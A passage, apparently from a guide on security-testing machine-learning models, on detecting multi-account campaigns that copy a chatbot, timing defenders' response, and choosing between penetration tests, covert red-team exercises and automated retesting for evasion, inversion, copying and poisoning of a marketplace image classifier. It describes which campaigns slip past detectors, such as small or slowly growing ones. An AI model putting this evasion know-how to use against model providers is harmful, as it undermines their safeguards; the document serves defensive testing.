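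The method still has serious limits. The 50 accounts made up at least 14 per cent of those under observation. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Honest customers who ran a standard set of maths questions from several accounts triggered the alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks, because a company comparing chatbots looks much like one copying them. Campaigns that grew slowly while the detector was learning what was normal were also much harder to catch.

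An alarm rarely identified the whole campaign. In the development data, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts. Information about payments or devices can help find the rest. When Khilar supplied 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, the method identified 96 to 100 per cent of all the accounts in that campaign. However, this test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know.

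Detection can be worthwhile even if some attackers evade it. Khilar trained small models on the answers from each campaign. The campaigns that evaded every detector produced at most 42 per cent of the improvement from a detectable campaign.

A weak signal also takes longer to detect. The average number of weeks the best possible test needs is about

ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and D measures how much a campaign changes the detector's weekly scores. If α is 1 per cent, a campaign with D = 1 takes about five weeks to detect, and one with D = 0.1 takes 46. Few clients would pay for a 46-week exercise. Testers can instead record a campaign's queries once, insert them into a year of stored traffic, and run the detector on the result. This takes far less time and needs no secrecy, but it tests only the software.

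### Measuring how well the defenders did

Harguess and Ward judge defenders by how well they detect or block an attack. To compare one exercise with another, the client also needs to record how many queries the testers made before the first alarm, how long the staff took to stop the attack, and how much harm the attacker could have done by then.

The total number of queries before the attack stops is

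n + rt,

where n is the number before the first alarm, r is the number of attack queries per day, and t is the number of days between the alarm and an effective response. Suppose a seller with ten accounts makes 400 uploads a day in a 2,000-upload boundary search. If the detector raises an alarm after 45 uploads and staff stop the search two days later, the seller has made 845 uploads and is less than halfway through. If staff take five days, the search is already over.

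A detector that needed 20 uploads instead of 45 would save the marketplace only an hour and a half, while responding a day sooner would prevent 400 uploads. A client that tests only the software could easily spend its money on the wrong improvement.

Staff also have to stop the whole attack. If they suspend only three of the ten accounts, the other seven can finish the remaining 1,155 uploads in about four days. The testers should therefore record what share of their accounts the staff found and the time of the first suspension.

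The measure of harm depends on the attack. For evasion, the testers can count the prohibited items that reached live listings and record how long each stayed there. For copying, they can train a model on only the answers they collected before the defenders stopped them, then check whether photographs designed to fool that model also fool the real classifier. The seller could finish the whole five-day copying campaign before a weekly monitoring report revealed it. For inversion, the testers can check whether they can reconstruct a recognisable face from the answers they collected. For poisoning, they can count the planted records left in the training data after the defenders have cleaned it.

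If nobody notices the attack, the report should say that the defenders did not detect it within 2,000 queries. It should also state how many other alarms the staff handled during the exercise. A client can make almost any detector catch the testers by lowering its threshold, but the staff may then be unable to keep up with the false alarms.

A single covert exercise gives one observation of how people respond. If staff notice the attack, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their chance of noticing a similar one runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Repeating the exercise soon afterwards won't help much, because the staff will be looking out for it. The client can measure how well the software detects attacks more precisely, by replaying 30 recorded searches in traffic from different weeks.

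### Matching the test to the question

The table shows which form of test suits each question a client might ask.

| Attack | Can it be done? | At what cost? | Would we notice? | Has a fix held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Penetration test with white-box access to a copy | Penetration test with black-box access, counting all queries and flagged ones | Covert search on the live system, plus replayed searches | Automated searches on every new model |
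| Inversion | Penetration test with white-box access, checked against the training data | Penetration test using only the outputs that customers see | Covert queries to the live system, stopping before any reconstruction of a real person | Automated attack after each change to the model or its outputs |
| Copying | Penetration test with the query limits lifted | Penetration test at several query budgets, using only the outputs that customers see | Covert campaign from several accounts, plus replayed campaigns | Automated copying after each change to the model or its outputs |
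| Poisoning | Penetration test that trains models on a replica | Tests of several doses on the replica, plus harmless marked records in the real intake | Covert upload of harmless marked records, which the client removes before training | Repeated training runs after each change to the filters or training method |

An assessment needs to be secret only if it tests whether anyone would notice an attack. If the marketplace can afford just one assessment and has no detector or staff watching for attacks, it should choose a penetration test, because it already knows it would probably miss a slow attack. A company that has fixed the weaknesses found in earlier tests and pays people to monitor its model will learn more from a covert red-team exercise.

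The marketplace can also combine the two by running the live search in the earlier plan without telling the monitoring staff about it, while the testers work openly with the engineers on the copy. The few people who know about the live search need to be able to stop it at any time. Afterwards, the testers and the monitoring staff can go through the logs together to find which signs the staff missed.

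### Testing after every model change

The marketplace releases a new classifier every month, so a yearly penetration test would examine one model in twelve. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking that repairs haven't introduced new problems and continuing to evaluate a system after release. The marketplace can automate much of this testing on a copy of each new classifier before it goes live.

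The automated test should include photographs that fooled earlier models, the 300 simple edits and a set of new boundary searches. With 30 searches, this takes less than two hours.

Thirty searches may be too few to reveal a change. If 12 of 30 succeed one month and 18 of 30 the next, the success rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from about −5 to +45. With 300 searches on each model and the same success rates, the interval would be 12 to 28 points. Those searches take about 17 hours, which is practical for a monthly release. The marketplace can decide in advance how large a rise should delay the new model.

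The detector needs regular tests as well. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks and left unchanged produced false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks instead of the intended 1 per cent. The marketplace can replay its recorded attacks in each month's ordinary traffic and count the attacks caught and the false alarms. The poisoning runs take much longer, so it makes more sense to repeat them when the filters, the labelling or the training method changes.

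The marketplace should also add new attacks to the automated tests as researchers publish them. It should have skilled testers look for other routes of attack at least once a year, or sooner if the marketplace gives sellers a new way to influence the model.
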